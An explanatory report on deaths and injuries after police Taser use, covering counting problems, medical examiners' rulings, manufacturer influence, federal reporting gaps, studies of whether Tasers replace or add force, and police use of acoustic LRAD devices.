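After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020 by kneeling on him, a team led by the Associated Press set out to count deaths after police used any kind of force that is not supposed to kill. *Key Findings From AP’s Investigation Into Police Force* (Dunklin, 2024) reports at least 1,036 such deaths from 2012 to 2021, about two a week. Medical officials named the police as a cause or contributor in about half of them. The most common kinds of force were Tasers and prone restraint, in which officers hold a person face down.

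The team had a stricter standard of proof than Reuters. It usually required government records and did not accept news reports or lawsuit claims as sufficient evidence. *This Is How Reporters Documented 1,000 Deaths After Police Force* (Stevens, Pritchard and Wieffering, 2024) describes about 7,000 requests to public agencies and more than $39,000 in fees. About 270 of the deaths the team confirmed were missing from all three of the best-known public databases.

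The total is still too low. The reporters suspected about 100 more deaths but could not confirm them, and some states restrict access to the records. They could document only one death in Philadelphia, a city of 1.6 million people, the same number as in Philadelphia, Mississippi, a town of about 7,000. Comparisons between cities may therefore reflect differences in access to records more than differences in police conduct.

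The Reuters and Associated Press totals overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Neither total is a count of people killed by Tasers. In July 2017 a homeowner in Deepstep, Georgia, called the police about Eurie Martin, a 58-year-old man with schizophrenia who had asked for a drink of water. When Martin ignored the deputies and kept walking, they fired Tasers at him. Once he was face down, they put their weight on him and used their Tasers 15 times. According to So, the autopsy attributed his death to an irregular heartbeat during police restraint.

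To know what the Tasers contributed to Martin's death, we would have to know whether he would have lived if the deputies had done everything else but not used them. A pathologist usually cannot learn that from a body. Police often combine Tasers with other force. Of the 442 lawsuits Reuters found, only 120 alleged that police used only a Taser.

### The missing denominator

Calculating a death rate for Tasers requires dividing deaths by the number of uses. The United States has no national count of uses, so estimates tend to start from figures published by Axon, the manufacturer. Axon reports 5,618,407 field uses by officers worldwide. An undated company brochure, *Tasers Are a Safer Alternative to Firearms*, gives more than 4 million, which is probably closer to the total for the period that Reuters covered.

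Both figures include other countries, while the deaths are American. A high estimate would place all 4 million uses in the United States, and a low one would place a quarter of them there. The quarter is an assumption for illustration, and the true share could be higher or lower. The number of deaths depends on whose account of the causes one accepts. In 2017 the company acknowledged 24 deaths, all from secondary injuries such as falls and fires.

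| Deaths counted | Rate with 4 million uses | Rate with 1 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 24 deaths that the company accepted | 6 per million | 24 per million |
| 163 deaths in which an official ruling named the Taser | 41 per million | 163 per million |
| 1,081 deaths after a Taser shock | 270 per million | 1,081 per million |

The risk could therefore be anywhere from about 1 in 167,000 to about 1 in 925. The estimate varies by a factor of four depending on the denominator, and by a factor of up to 45 depending on which deaths are attributed to the shocks. The top row is probably too low, because it is right only if no shock has ever stopped a heart. The bottom row is certainly too high, because some of the people it counts died of something else. Even with the middle row, a department can't tell whether to expect one death in 25,000 uses or one in 6,000.

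Without knowing how often police use Tasers, nobody can tell whether the weapon is becoming safer. Reuters found at least 49 deaths in 2018, about as many as in each of the previous two years. If police were using Tasers more often each year, the risk per use was falling, perhaps because newer models deliver a lower charge, but if use was declining, the risk was rising.

Police can count uses if required to. In England and Wales, officers fired Taser darts nearly 3,250 times in the year to March 2021 and used drive stun fewer than 80 times, according to official statistics cited by Bleetman and colleagues. Northamptonshire Police (2026), an English force, publishes monthly figures that separate drawing or aiming a Taser from firing it. This matters because a force that counts every drawn Taser as a use will appear to have a much lower death rate per use than one that counts only shocks.

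Even with such records, a year with 3,250 firings and no deaths would rule out only a risk above about 1 in 1,100, by the rule of three. Police in the United States use the weapons many more times, and the weapons keep electronic logs, but no law requires all departments to pool the logs.

### Sudden deaths before and after adoption

Researchers can get around this problem by dividing deaths by arrests, which police do count. Lee, Vittinghoff and colleagues (2009) did this in *Relation of Taser (Electrical Stun Gun) Deployment*, the California survey that found a 6.4-fold rise in sudden deaths in custody. In the five years before adopting Tasers, the 50 cities had 0.93 such deaths per 100,000 arrests. The rate rose to 5.96 in the first full year with Tasers, then fell to 1.44 in the next four years, which was not significantly different from the rate before adoption.

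These rates depend on very few deaths. The cities in the survey averaged about 2,900 arrests a year, so 50 of them would have made about 146,000. That implies between one and two sudden deaths a year before adoption and about nine in the first full year. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 3.2-fold to 12.8-fold, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase, but its size is uncertain.

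If the shock posed a constant danger, the death rate should have stayed high for as long as officers used Tasers. Lee and colleagues suggest that officers used them too freely at first and then became more careful. That may be right, but they had no data on how often officers used Tasers, and they did not ask whether officers had used one in any of the deaths. Fatal police shootings also more than doubled in the first full year, and an effect of the shock on the heart could not explain that increase.

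A statewide change in drug use is not a good explanation either, because the cities adopted Tasers in different years. The true increase may have been larger, because several California cities with well-publicised deaths refused to take part. Nine of the ten largest cities outside the state also refused (the tenth, Detroit, did not use Tasers). The study is a good reason to look more closely at the first year after adoption, but we cannot tell from it how many people Tasers killed.

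### Why official rulings differ

Reuters and the Associated Press both relied on medical examiners and coroners to say why people died. Medical examiners are doctors, but coroners in most states do not have to be, and some are elected officials. Both decide the cause of death, such as cardiac arrest, and the manner, which is natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. Homicide here means that another person's actions led to the death, whether or not anyone committed a crime.

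Officials can reach opposite conclusions about similar deaths. *Accident or Homicide?* (Weiss, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) compares Riverside and San Bernardino, two neighbouring California counties with similar populations and kinds of arrest-related death. In both, the sheriff's office also acts as coroner. Riverside classified 11 of its 13 deaths as homicides, and San Bernardino classified none of its 12 as homicides. Across the country, local offices that investigated deaths in their own communities classified nearly 50% of them as accidents, compared with about 30% for state offices.

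Some of the disagreement is about intent. Alex Dold, a 29-year-old with schizophrenia, died in Washington state in 2017 after officers shocked him with Tasers, punched him and left him face down. Stanley Adams, the pathologist who performed the autopsy, called the death a homicide. His superior, Daniel Selove, changed the ruling to an accident because he did not believe the officers had meant to kill Dold. The local prosecutor then cited Selove's ruling when he cleared the officers.

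The National Association of Medical Examiners allows but does not require its members to consider intent in restraint deaths. Both doctors could therefore defend their choice, even though it affected whether the officers might face charges. The Associated Press database includes 443 deaths that officials had ruled accidental, and prosecutors charged officers in only two of them.

### Excited delirium

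For decades, officials could also attribute a death to "excited delirium", a supposed state of extreme agitation that could kill by itself. Physicians for Human Rights' *“Excited Delirium” and Deaths in Police Custody* traces the term to Charles Wetli, a Miami pathologist, and David Fishbain, who used it in case reports on cocaine intoxication in 1981 and 1985. Wetli soon extended his theory to more than 12 Black women in Miami, arguing that sex combined with small amounts of cocaine had killed them.

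Then a 14-year-old girl died in similar circumstances with no cocaine in her body. Wetli's supervisor, Joseph Davis, reviewed the files and concluded that all the women, 19 by then, had been murdered. Investigators eventually held a serial killer responsible for as many as 32 deaths. Wetli still maintained that cocaine had killed some of the women, and he suggested without evidence that Black men might be genetically prone to die of cocaine-related delirium.

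Wetli's mistake does not prove that excited delirium never kills anyone. The more serious objection is that no rigorous research has examined how often people with the supposed condition die when nobody restrains them, according to Physicians for Human Rights. If the condition is fatal by itself, some of them should die without being restrained. Without comparing deaths with and without restraint, a doctor has no good way to separate the effects of the condition from those of the Taser, the struggle or the weight of the officers.

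The theory was useful to TASER International because it offered a cause of death other than the company's weapon. Researchers and expert witnesses who worked for the company wrote many of the articles about the theory. In 2007 the company bought many copies of the book *Excited Delirium Syndrome* and gave them away. Vincent Di Maio, who wrote the book with his wife, was an expert witness for the company. He later acknowledged under oath that the two of them had "come up with" the name of the syndrome.

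Doctors outside the company also took the idea seriously. The American Medical Association (2009) noted that excited delirium was not a validated diagnosis in the standard manuals but was more accepted by forensic pathologists. That year, the American College of Emergency Physicians recognised the condition and urged doctors and paramedics to treat it quickly with sedatives such as ketamine.

Supporters of this advice wanted officers to treat extreme agitation as a medical emergency instead of fighting the person. But sedatives can slow breathing, which is dangerous for someone officers are holding face down. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from AP's investigation into fatal police encounters involving injections of sedatives* counts at least 94 people who died after sedation and police restraint from 2012 to 2021. The reporters could not determine how much the drugs contributed to the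 deaths.

Officials have cited excited delirium in their rulings on 276 deaths after stun-gun use since 2000, according to Criminal Legal News. The magazine takes this as a sign that the real cause was electrocution, but drugs or restraint could also have killed these people. The figure does show how often officials could cite something other than the weapon, though some may have cited both.

In 2023 the National Association of Medical Examiners and the American College of Emergency Physicians both distanced themselves from the concept of excited delirium. Death certificates that officials had already signed did not change, so anyone who uses them to measure the risk of Tasers will still find deaths attributed to the condition.

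### The company and the medical examiners

TASER International also challenged individual rulings. It sued Kohler, an Ohio medical examiner who had ruled three deaths homicides and partly blamed the Taser. The company's experts argued that drugs or an acute psychiatric condition had probably caused fatal heart rhythms, according to VICE News. The judge agreed with the company and, as Weiss and colleagues report, required Kohler to change the homicide rulings and remove the Taser from the causes of death.

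A manufacturer is entitled to contest a ruling it thinks is wrong, and the judge had heard evidence from the company's experts. But the president of the National Association of Medical Examiners described the company's action as "dangerously close to intimidation". After the case, examiners had to consider the possibility of a lawsuit if they named a Taser, but not if they left it out. Counts that depend on their rulings may therefore be too low.

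The company has also used gentler methods. In a 2018 web presentation called "Managing Your Medical Examiner", Mark Kroll, then a member of its board, advised police and prosecutors to use a company checklist and "control the narrative" by collecting the dead person's criminal and medical history. He also suggested finding friendly experts to counter a hostile pathologist. Kroll told the Associated Press that examiners' opinions on the manner of death reflect personal bias and local politics and are not "infallible truth".

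Kroll had also worked with Wetli and Michael Brave, a company lawyer, on *Medical Examiner Collection of Comprehensive, Objective Medical Evidence for Conducted Electrical Weapons*, a set of slides that disclosed Brave's employment. Such advice can be useful because the time between a shock and a collapse is important evidence about the cause, but it would be more trustworthy from someone who did not sell the weapon.

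In 2021 Brave sent more than a dozen documents to North Dakota's chief medical examiner, Barrie Miller, while she was deciding what caused Ryan Pederson's death. Police had fired Tasers at Pederson and held him face down. Some of the documents were research papers co-written by company officials. Four days later, Miller attributed the death to agitation from methamphetamine and to exertion with physical restraint, and did not mention the Taser. Brave says that Miller had asked him how Tasers work and that he was not trying to influence her. Only one of the three Tasers had connected, and Miller might have reached the same conclusion without his help.

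Police and politicians also put pressure on examiners. In a 2011 survey of the National Association of Medical Examiners, 22% of members said elected or appointed officials had pressed them to change a cause or manner of death. A quarter of those who resisted said they had suffered for it, in some cases by losing their jobs. The survey was not specific to Tasers or deaths during arrest.

Axon attributes most deaths after Taser use to drugs, heart disease and other force used by police, and says most rulings against its weapons are misinformed. It says Tasers are "not risk free" but are the safest and most effective less-lethal tool available to police. Its spokesman, Steve Tuttle, told Reuters that the rulings were unreliable because nobody had peer-reviewed them. He added, according to Longreads, that examiners might list too many factors for fear of being criticized for leaving one out.

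Tuttle's second point is reasonable, since a ruling that a Taser "contributed" may mean very little. But an examiner can also leave out a factor that mattered, and the company's efforts have encouraged that kind of error. The company keeps its own database of deaths that occurred around the time of Taser use, which might help settle some of the dispute, but it declined to share the database with Reuters.

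### Federal records

Since 2000, Congress has tried to get a proper count of deaths in custody. *Death in Custody Reporting Act* (James 2023), a history for members of Congress, describes a Justice Department programme that began collecting data on arrest-related deaths in 2003. The programme recorded only about half of these deaths between 2003 and 2011, partly because the state officials who reported them had no common definitions or methods. The department ended the programme in 2014.

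In a 2015 pilot study, the department's statisticians tested a better method. They searched news reports first, then asked police and medical examiners to confirm what they had found. They identified 424 deaths, 89% of them from the news. Officials considered using this method nationally but abandoned the idea, and in 2018 they chose to rely on quarterly reports from the states.

By then Congress had passed a stronger law, the Death in Custody Reporting Act of 2013. It required federal agencies to report deaths and let the department withhold up to 10% of a state's money from one grant programme if the state did not report its own. The department should have published a report by December 2016, but it did not begin collecting the states' data under the act until the 2019 financial year. Congress's auditors later found nearly 1,000 deaths in custody during the 2021 financial year that states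 had not reported. *How We Analyzed the Justice Department's Death in Custody Data* (Mahajan, 2025) also found serious problems in the records.

The FBI's voluntary collection of data on police use of force is separate from the count of arrest-related deaths because police representatives wanted it to be. In 2016 the Justice Department's statisticians proposed a joint programme covering both. A task force of state and local police agencies turned it down, partly because members feared that the department would use the data to punish agencies. A voluntary system may win more cooperation, but departments with the worst records have the most reason not to take part.

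Death certificates do not supply the missing data. Software at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention classifies a death as involving police only if the examiner wrote a word such as "police" on the certificate. Dunklin reports that the resulting data identified police involvement in at most 34% of the deaths that the Associated Press found. Official statistics also miss deaths from other kinds of police violence, including shootings. According to IHME, a health research institute, they missed more than 55% of all deaths from police violence between 1980 and 2018.

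In 2024 the Justice Department began a study of the risk of death when police use conducted energy devices, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Taser had been invented 50 years earlier. The department also continues to publish figures on deaths in custody and during arrest for federal agencies. The latest tables, announced on 1 October in *Justice Department Releases Federal Deaths in Custody and During Arrest Statistics* (2026), cover the 2024 financial year. They leave out deaths involving only local police, who make most arrests.

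A bill introduced in October 2026 would change how the department collects the rest. According to Congressman Steve Cohen's *Representatives Cohen, Kamlager-Dove and Scott Introduce the Death in Custody Reporting Reform* (2026), the bill would make clear which agencies must report, include deaths in hospitals and immigration detention, and return data collection to a statistical agency. It would also require a new checkbox for deaths in custody, which the American Bar Association has urged the government to add to the standard death certificate. The count would then no longer depend on an examiner's choice of words.

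Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey introduced a narrower bill on 19 November. It would require federal immigration authorities to report more quickly and fully on deaths in detention and during arrests, pursuits and other encounters, according to News From The States' *NJ senator demands better public reporting on deaths in immigrant jails* (2026). Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Even a complete count of deaths would not give a death rate for Tasers unless police also had to report how often they use them.

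## Replacing guns or adding force

A police department that knew the exact risk of death from a Taser shock would still need to know what its officers would have done without the weapon. In 2001, police in Westminster, Colorado, forced their way into a bathroom where a suicidal 13-year-old girl had barricaded herself. She charged at them with two butcher knives, and an officer stopped her safely with an M26 Taser. *Stunning Trends in Shocking Crimes* (Kedir, 2007) takes this story from the manufacturer's literature, in which the officers agreed that they would otherwise have had to use lethal force.

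Substitution means using a Taser in place of a gun or a baton, as those officers did. Addition means using one when the officer would otherwise have talked, used their hands or done nothing. Addition isn't always worse for the person being shocked, because a short shock may do less damage than a long struggle on the pavement. But it is a different reason for buying the weapon and needs different evidence.

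*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) explains how buying Tasers can both replace some gun use and add force elsewhere. It imagines an officer choosing between persuasion, physical force and a gun by weighing the time each takes, the risk of injury to both people and the chance of punishment. A Taser is usually less dangerous to the suspect than a gun and less likely to get the officer into trouble, so the officer will sometimes use it instead of shooting. It may also be safer for the officer than grappling and quicker than talking, so the officer may use it instead of those too. Researchers call overusing Tasers for convenience "lazy cop syndrome".

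### What to compare a shock with

Anyone who compares a Taser only with a gun assumes that every shock replaces a gunshot, which almost guarantees that the Taser will look better. *When Tasers Fail* (Gilbert, Caputo and Hing, 2019), an investigation for the American public radio newsroom APM Reports, notes that Axon's website keeps a running count of the hundreds of thousands of lives the company says it has saved. Any such count depends on how many shocks replaced lethal force.

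A fairer comparison includes the share of Taser shocks that replace a gunshot. If the alternatives to all the other shocks would have killed nobody, Tasers save lives overall when that share, multiplied by the risk of death from a police gunshot, is greater than the risk of death from a shock. If half of the people police shoot die and a shock kills one person in 6,000 (the higher of the two estimates based on official rulings), Tasers save lives when more than about one shock in 3,000 replaces a gunshot. If a shock kills one person in 925, the highest estimate, the threshold is about one in 460.

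This is a strong argument for the weapon, because such a small share of shocks has to replace gunshots. But it covers only deaths. It leaves out the pain and injuries of people who would otherwise have faced no force, as well as failed shocks that make an encounter more violent.

### Fewer injuries

The best evidence in favour of Tasers concerns injuries. *Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events* (MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith, 2009) analysed 24,380 incidents in which officers from 12 US police departments used force between 1998 and 2007. After allowing for other differences between incidents, it found that the odds of injury to the suspect were 65% lower when officers used a conducted energy device, such as a Taser. Odds compare the number of people hurt with the number unhurt, so the fall in risk is smaller than 65%. If 40 in every 100 suspects would otherwise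 have been hurt, about 19 would be hurt when officers used a Taser. The study found no link between Tasers and injuries to officers.

Police in Orlando and Austin also had records from before and after they adopted Tasers. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the research, reports that the injury rate among suspects fell by more than half in Orlando and by 30% in Austin, while the rate among officers fell by 60% in Orlando and 25% in Austin. In Richland County, South Carolina, however, Tasers made no difference to the likelihood of injury for either group. Another study for the Institute compared seven agencies that had Tasers with six that did not. It linked the weapons to a 70% decrease in injuries to officers and a 40% decrease in injuries to suspects but, according to the Institute, found no difference in suspects' deaths or in severe injuries to officers.

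Most of these studies measure injuries per incident in which police used force. That rate can fall without anyone being safer if officers use Tasers where they would otherwise have used no force. Suppose officers use force 100 times a year and injure 40 people. They then get Tasers and use force 150 times, injuring 45. The injury rate has fallen from 40% to 30%, but five more people are hurt. This could happen in practice. Ba and Grogger note that the Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in the year before it adopted Tasers and 469 in the year after, though other changes could explain the rise. Officers in Orlando also used force more often after Tasers arrived, but the suspects' injury rate fell so much that incidents would have had to more than double for as many suspects to be hurt as before. In Austin the number of incidents fell.

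These figures also depend on whether dart punctures count as injuries. Ba and Grogger cite a calculation by Kaminski and colleagues in which Tasers injured 81% of suspects with punctures included and 32% without them. Most researchers leave punctures out, which is reasonable because the wounds are small, but it makes the Taser look better compared with an armlock that leaves a bruise.

Pepper spray may be a better choice than a Taser for avoiding injury to suspects. MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith found that it lowered their odds of injury by 69%, but slightly raised the odds for officers. Nielsen and colleagues averaged the injury rates in the studies they rated as high quality, and got 6% for pepper spray, 27% for Tasers, 31% for physical force, 41% for batons and 96% for police dogs. Officers may use spray on people who are resisting less, which would make it look safer than it is. But according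 to Nielsen and colleagues, *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) adjusted for differences between incidents and still found that the risk of injury was 81% lower with spray than with a Taser. A department that already had spray therefore had less to gain from Tasers than the comparison with physical force suggests.

### Chicago gives Tasers to patrol officers

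To tell whether Tasers replace other kinds of force or add to them, researchers have to look at all the force officers use, with or without Tasers. Ba and Grogger did this in Chicago, where only sergeants and training officers had Tasers until March 2010. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. Ba and Grogger used the sergeants and training officers, who had Tasers throughout, as a comparison group. They attributed any change among patrol officers beyond the change in that group to the new Tasers. Their data covered 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015, of which 733 involved firearms.

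| Monthly incidents per 100 officers | Before March 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers: Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers: firearm | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Patrol officers: all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Comparison group: all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

At first, Tasers mostly added force. Ba and Grogger estimate that they raised patrol officers' total use of force by just over 10%, though the result was only marginally significant. In late 2012 the department bought a new model and retrained its officers. By then the manufacturer's course covered the risks to the heart and officers' personal liability for excessive force. Patrol officers' use of Tasers fell by about half. For this later period, Ba and Grogger estimate that having Tasers reduced total force by 14%, and that officers used them in place of both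 gentler and harsher methods, but not in place of guns.

The 14% reduction is less certain than it sounds. Patrol officers used force about as often after they got Tasers as before. Ba and Grogger estimate a reduction because use of force rose among sergeants, the comparison group, and they assume it would have risen by the same amount among patrol officers without Tasers. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010, which supports the assumption, but something else may have changed among the sergeants afterwards.

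After the retraining, injuries per 100 patrol officers were about a quarter lower than they would otherwise have been, on the same assumption. Injuries to civilians did not change significantly in either period.

Ba and Grogger found no significant effect on the use of firearms, and reached the same conclusion in a shorter paper, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). Firearm incidents were too rare for most of the new Taser incidents to have replaced them. Patrol officers' Taser incidents rose by 0.53 a month per 100 officers, while their firearm incidents had numbered only 0.05. Even if Tasers had prevented every firearm incident, that would account for only about a tenth of the new Taser incidents.

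But the study can't rule out that Tasers occasionally replaced shootings, which would be enough to save lives. If one Taser incident in 460 had replaced a shooting, firearm incidents would have fallen by about 0.001 a month per 100 officers. The margin of error on the study's estimate was more than 20 times that drop.

### The London trial

The only large randomised trial took place in the City of London, the capital's small financial district, which has its own police force. In *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* (2019), Ariel, Lawes and colleagues tested whether the presence of a Taser changed how officers and the public behaved. Between June 2016 and June 2017, they randomly assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 front-line shifts and compared these with 400 shifts without one. According to the University of Cambridge, the trial covered 5,981 incidents.

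Officers carrying Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on the Taser-free shifts. Their colleagues without Tasers used it 19% more often, and the rate for the whole police force was 23% higher. "Force" here included handcuffing and restraint. Officers drew their Tasers only nine times in the year and fired them twice, so the shocks cannot explain the increase. Ariel attributes it to the "weapons effect", a psychological theory that seeing a weapon makes people more aggressive. By this explanation, suspects reacted to the Taser and officers then reacted to the suspects, but the researchers did not observe that sequence directly.

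The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers in England and Wales, objected that the police force sends Taser carriers to more dangerous incidents. PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* quotes the Federation's spokesman as saying that these officers are "naturally involved" in more of them. This could explain part of the 48%. But if Taser carriers had only taken over the dangerous calls, their colleagues should have used less force than usual, and they used more. The way controllers divided calls within a shift also doesn't easily explain the 23% rise across the whole police force.

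The Federation's other objection, that the numbers are tiny, is right about assaults on officers. There were six on Taser shifts and three on the others, which the researchers treat as an important doubling. If Tasers made no difference, nine assaults would still split at least that unevenly about half the time. The same caution applies to complaints from the public, where the result favours Tasers, with five on Taser shifts and nine on the others.

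The trial is good evidence that carrying a Taser can increase the use of force even when the officer doesn't fire it. The effect might be smaller in the United States, where the public already sees a gun on every patrol officer's belt. Ariel recommended hiding the Tasers. David Lawes, a City of London chief superintendent who co-wrote the study, still considered the weapons a sensible response to terrorism and violent crime, and said his police force was looking into a different holster.

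### Police shootings

Officers can choose a Taser over a gun in a controlled setting. Ba and Grogger describe a training exercise by Sousa and colleagues in which 32 officers had Tasers and 32 did not. When a role-player offered potentially lethal resistance, 17 of the officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of the officers with Tasers.

The best evidence from real policing that Tasers replace guns comes from places where courts have restricted them. In *Estate of Armstrong v. Village of Pinehurst* (January 2016), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit limited Tasers to situations of immediate danger. Boehme, Kaminski and Leasure (2022), in *A comparative interrupted time-series assessing the impact of the Armstrong decision*, found that police shootings then rose in the states under that court, while weekly shootings fell in comparable states elsewhere. UC Merced's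 *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024) reports that Monroe, Hatz and Eck, who studied appeals courts across the country, linked changes in how strictly the courts limited Tasers to a rise in the number of people police shot dead.

The Fourth Circuit ruled out Tasers only where nobody was in immediate danger, and an officer could not lawfully shoot in those situations either, so the ruling could only have increased shootings indirectly. For example, an officer might have held back the Taser, and the struggle might then have got worse until someone reached for a weapon. This is plausible, but police in those states may also have changed in other ways after 2016, and a count of shootings can't distinguish between these explanations.

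Axon's list of research includes a 2014 study by Ferdik and colleagues that found fewer fatal police shootings in agencies with looser Taser policies. Agencies choose their own policies, so those with looser ones may differ in other ways that affect shootings. The court studies avoid this problem because police departments do not choose their appeals court. Those studies are a serious reason to think that Tasers sometimes prevent gunfire, though nobody has reliably estimated how often.

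### When the shock does not work

A Taser can replace a gun only if it stops the person. Over the years, the manufacturer claimed field success rates between 80% and 97%. Gilbert and colleagues asked police in the 20 largest US cities for their records and received usable data from 12, covering more than 30,000 Taser uses. Officers rated Tasers effective 55% of the time in Indianapolis, 57% in Los Angeles and 80% in El Paso, the highest figure. Seven of the 12 departments had rates below 70%.

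These figures are not comparable between cities because Los Angeles counted every trigger pull, while New York counted each officer's Taser once per incident. If an officer needed three shocks to subdue someone, Los Angeles would record a 33% success rate and New York 100%.

Comparing models within one city avoids this problem. In New York, Los Angeles and Houston, which had nearly 14,900 uses in total, officers rated the lower-charge X2 or X26P six to seven percentage points less effective than earlier models. The X2's darts also spread at a narrower angle, so an officer had to stand at least nine feet away for them to land the recommended 12 inches apart. In New York and Fort Worth, about three-quarters of shots came from seven feet or less. But the X26P kept the dart angle of the X26, so the angle is unlikely to explain the decline in Los Angeles. The lower charge is a more likely cause.

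Axon replied that Tasers are the most studied less-lethal tool on an officer's belt, and that police databases may leave out cases in which a person gave up at the sight of the weapon. The second point is fair. The Police Federation says that in 85% of British incidents involving a Taser, officers only have to aim its red dot at the person. But an officer who has already decided to fire needs to know how often firing works. Axon also says that the newer models were as effective as the old ones in its tests. The only such study it has made public involved four people, who received two shocks each.

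Gilbert and colleagues also found 258 people whom police shot dead between 2015 and 2017 after a Taser failed to subdue them. That was about one in 12 fatal police shootings in those years, according to WCBE (2019), a public radio station in Ohio. In 106 of the cases, the person became more violent after the shock. Some of these people might have attacked anyway, and the total doesn't include encounters in which a Taser worked and nobody fired a gun. Still, these cases show that officers often try and fail to use a Taser instead of a gun.

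One of the 258 was Phil Grenon, a 76-year-old man with a mental illness who confronted police at his flat in Burlington, Vermont, in March 2016, holding a knife in each hand. An officer fired a Taser as Grenon slammed the door, but it had no effect. Almost four hours later the police went in and found him standing silently in the shower, still holding the knives. They tried a chemical irritant and then fired a Taser X2 from three or four feet away. Grenon screamed, brushed the darts off his sweater and came at them with the knives. Another Taser failed to stop him, and an officer shot him.

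When the officers fired the Taser in the bathroom, their alternative was to keep waiting, because Grenon was alone and could hurt only himself. The Taser was gentler than a gun, but not gentler than waiting. Brandon del Pozo, the police chief, said afterwards that he would not make the same plan again. His department bought a truck and equipped it for standoffs with tools that include an eight-foot pole with a curved end, which can pin a person to a wall.

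In Los Angeles, by contrast, the police department published figures in March 2016 showing that its Tasers had become less effective as officers switched to the X26P, and in June it agreed to buy 4,400 more Tasers. A records request by Gilbert and colleagues turned up no research by the department into the cause of the decline.

### How use spread and where it narrowed

Taser International promoted its weapon for use on "dangerous, combative, or high risk individuals", and some departments did use it that way. *The TASER as a less-lethal force alternative* found that almost all of the 243 uses in one large department from 2002 to 2004 were against violent suspects. Elsewhere, Kedir found reports of officers using Tasers on unarmed or disturbed people who threatened nobody, including children, elderly people and pregnant women. Adams and Jennison (2007), in *What we do not know about police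 use of Tasers™*, found no consensus on policy, and departments were using Tasers in place of different kinds of force.

The evidence on injuries may have encouraged this function creep. Justifying Tasers as safer than a struggle, rather than safer than a gun, lets officers use them on anyone they might otherwise grab, not only on people they might otherwise shoot. The National Institute of Justice's injury study recommended allowing Tasers against "defensive" resistance, such as pulling away, and most agencies in a national survey already did so. Because of concerns about overuse, the study also advised a limit of three standard five-second cycles and recommended that departments ban or tightly restrict shocks to people in handcuffs.

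Drive stun mainly causes pain, so it is suited to this wider use of making people obey. In 2004, Seattle police stopped Malaika Brooks, who was seven months pregnant, for speeding. She refused to sign the ticket or get out of her car, and an officer gave her three drive-stun shocks in less than a minute. Lexipol, a company that writes policies for police departments, describes a case in which a prisoner, Altony Brooks, was already in handcuffs when he refused to have his photograph taken at a county jail.

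Federal appeals courts have since set limits. In *Mattos v. Agarano* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that the force Malaika Brooks described was excessive, but that the officers were immune from her claim because the law had been unclear at the time. Police Chief Magazine's *Chief's Counsel* advised departments in the rest of the country to check their practices against the ruling.

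The *Armstrong* ruling went further. Ronald Armstrong, a mentally ill man, left a hospital in Pinehurst, North Carolina, and wrapped his arms and legs around a signpost when police came to take him back. An officer gave him five drive-stun shocks in about two minutes. The police then pulled him off the post and held him face down, and he died. The Fourth Circuit held that the force was excessive, but these officers also had immunity. The ruling applies in five states. Police Magazine's *ECDs and Use-of-Force Law* summarises it as making the Taser a tool for protection and not for compelling compliance.

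Some departments have narrowed their rules. Chicago's policy allows Tasers against people who actively resist or attack, but not against those who resist passively. Los Angeles revised its policies after 2016, and officials credit the changes with a large drop in Taser use. Stanford Law School's *Police Use of Force Policies Across America* (2025) reports that 79% of the departments it surveyed require officers to try de-escalation before using force, a rule that directly addresses the problem of added force. ICE's plan for its shock gloves, by contrast, includes using them on people who resist passively. If the courts treat the gloves like Tasers, that use would be unlawful in the Fourth Circuit unless someone was in immediate danger.

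## Acoustic devices: a loudspeaker used as a weapon

Lawyers for New York City raised the question of whether the painfully loud tone of the LRAD, the main brand of acoustic hailing device, is a kind of force. The judges who limited Tasers never had to ask this about electric shocks. If sound is not force, police need no force policy for the device, no report after each use, and no rule about how close to people they may point it.

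### From warships to city streets

In October 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat full of explosives attacked the USS Cole, an American destroyer refuelling in Yemen, and killed 17 sailors. The LRAD came out of the military's response to that attack, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Edrei v. Bratton* (Katzmann, 2018). A crew could use it to warn off an approaching boat and, if the boat kept coming, to send out sound loud enough to cause pain or damage hearing. The two functions complement each other at sea, because someone who ignores a clear warning from a long way off is more likely to be hostile, and the crew can then try to repel them without firing a gun.

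The US military first used such long-range devices in Iraq in 2004, according to a fact sheet from the ACLU, a civil liberties group. That year the New York Police Department (NYPD) bought two large LRADs (Model 3300) ahead of the Republican National Convention. A department representative said they were for directing crowds to safety in a disaster. Over the next few years officers used them only occasionally, mainly for announcements.

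The LRAD's manufacturer, now called Genasys, insists that the device is not a weapon, Kidd reports in the University of Richmond's law and technology journal. The trade term, "acoustic hailing device", describes one of its two settings, in which the operator broadcasts live speech or a recording. In the other, called the deterrent tone or "area denial" function, the operator triggers a series of piercing beeps that can reach the device's maximum volume.

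This label was true but incomplete, unlike the Taser's old label, "non-lethal". It also meant that no existing rule obviously applied. Federal officials had argued about whether the Taser's darts made it a firearm, but an LRAD fires nothing. Police policies on the use of force tend to name the weapons they cover, and a department that has bought a loudspeaker has little reason to add it to the list. The protesters who later sued New York alleged that the NYPD's rules on force did not cover the LRAD and that the department had not trained its officers properly. By early 2018, according to Kidd, many police departments with LRADs still lacked specific training and written policies. The label is probably not the only reason, because some of these departments may hardly ever have used the device.

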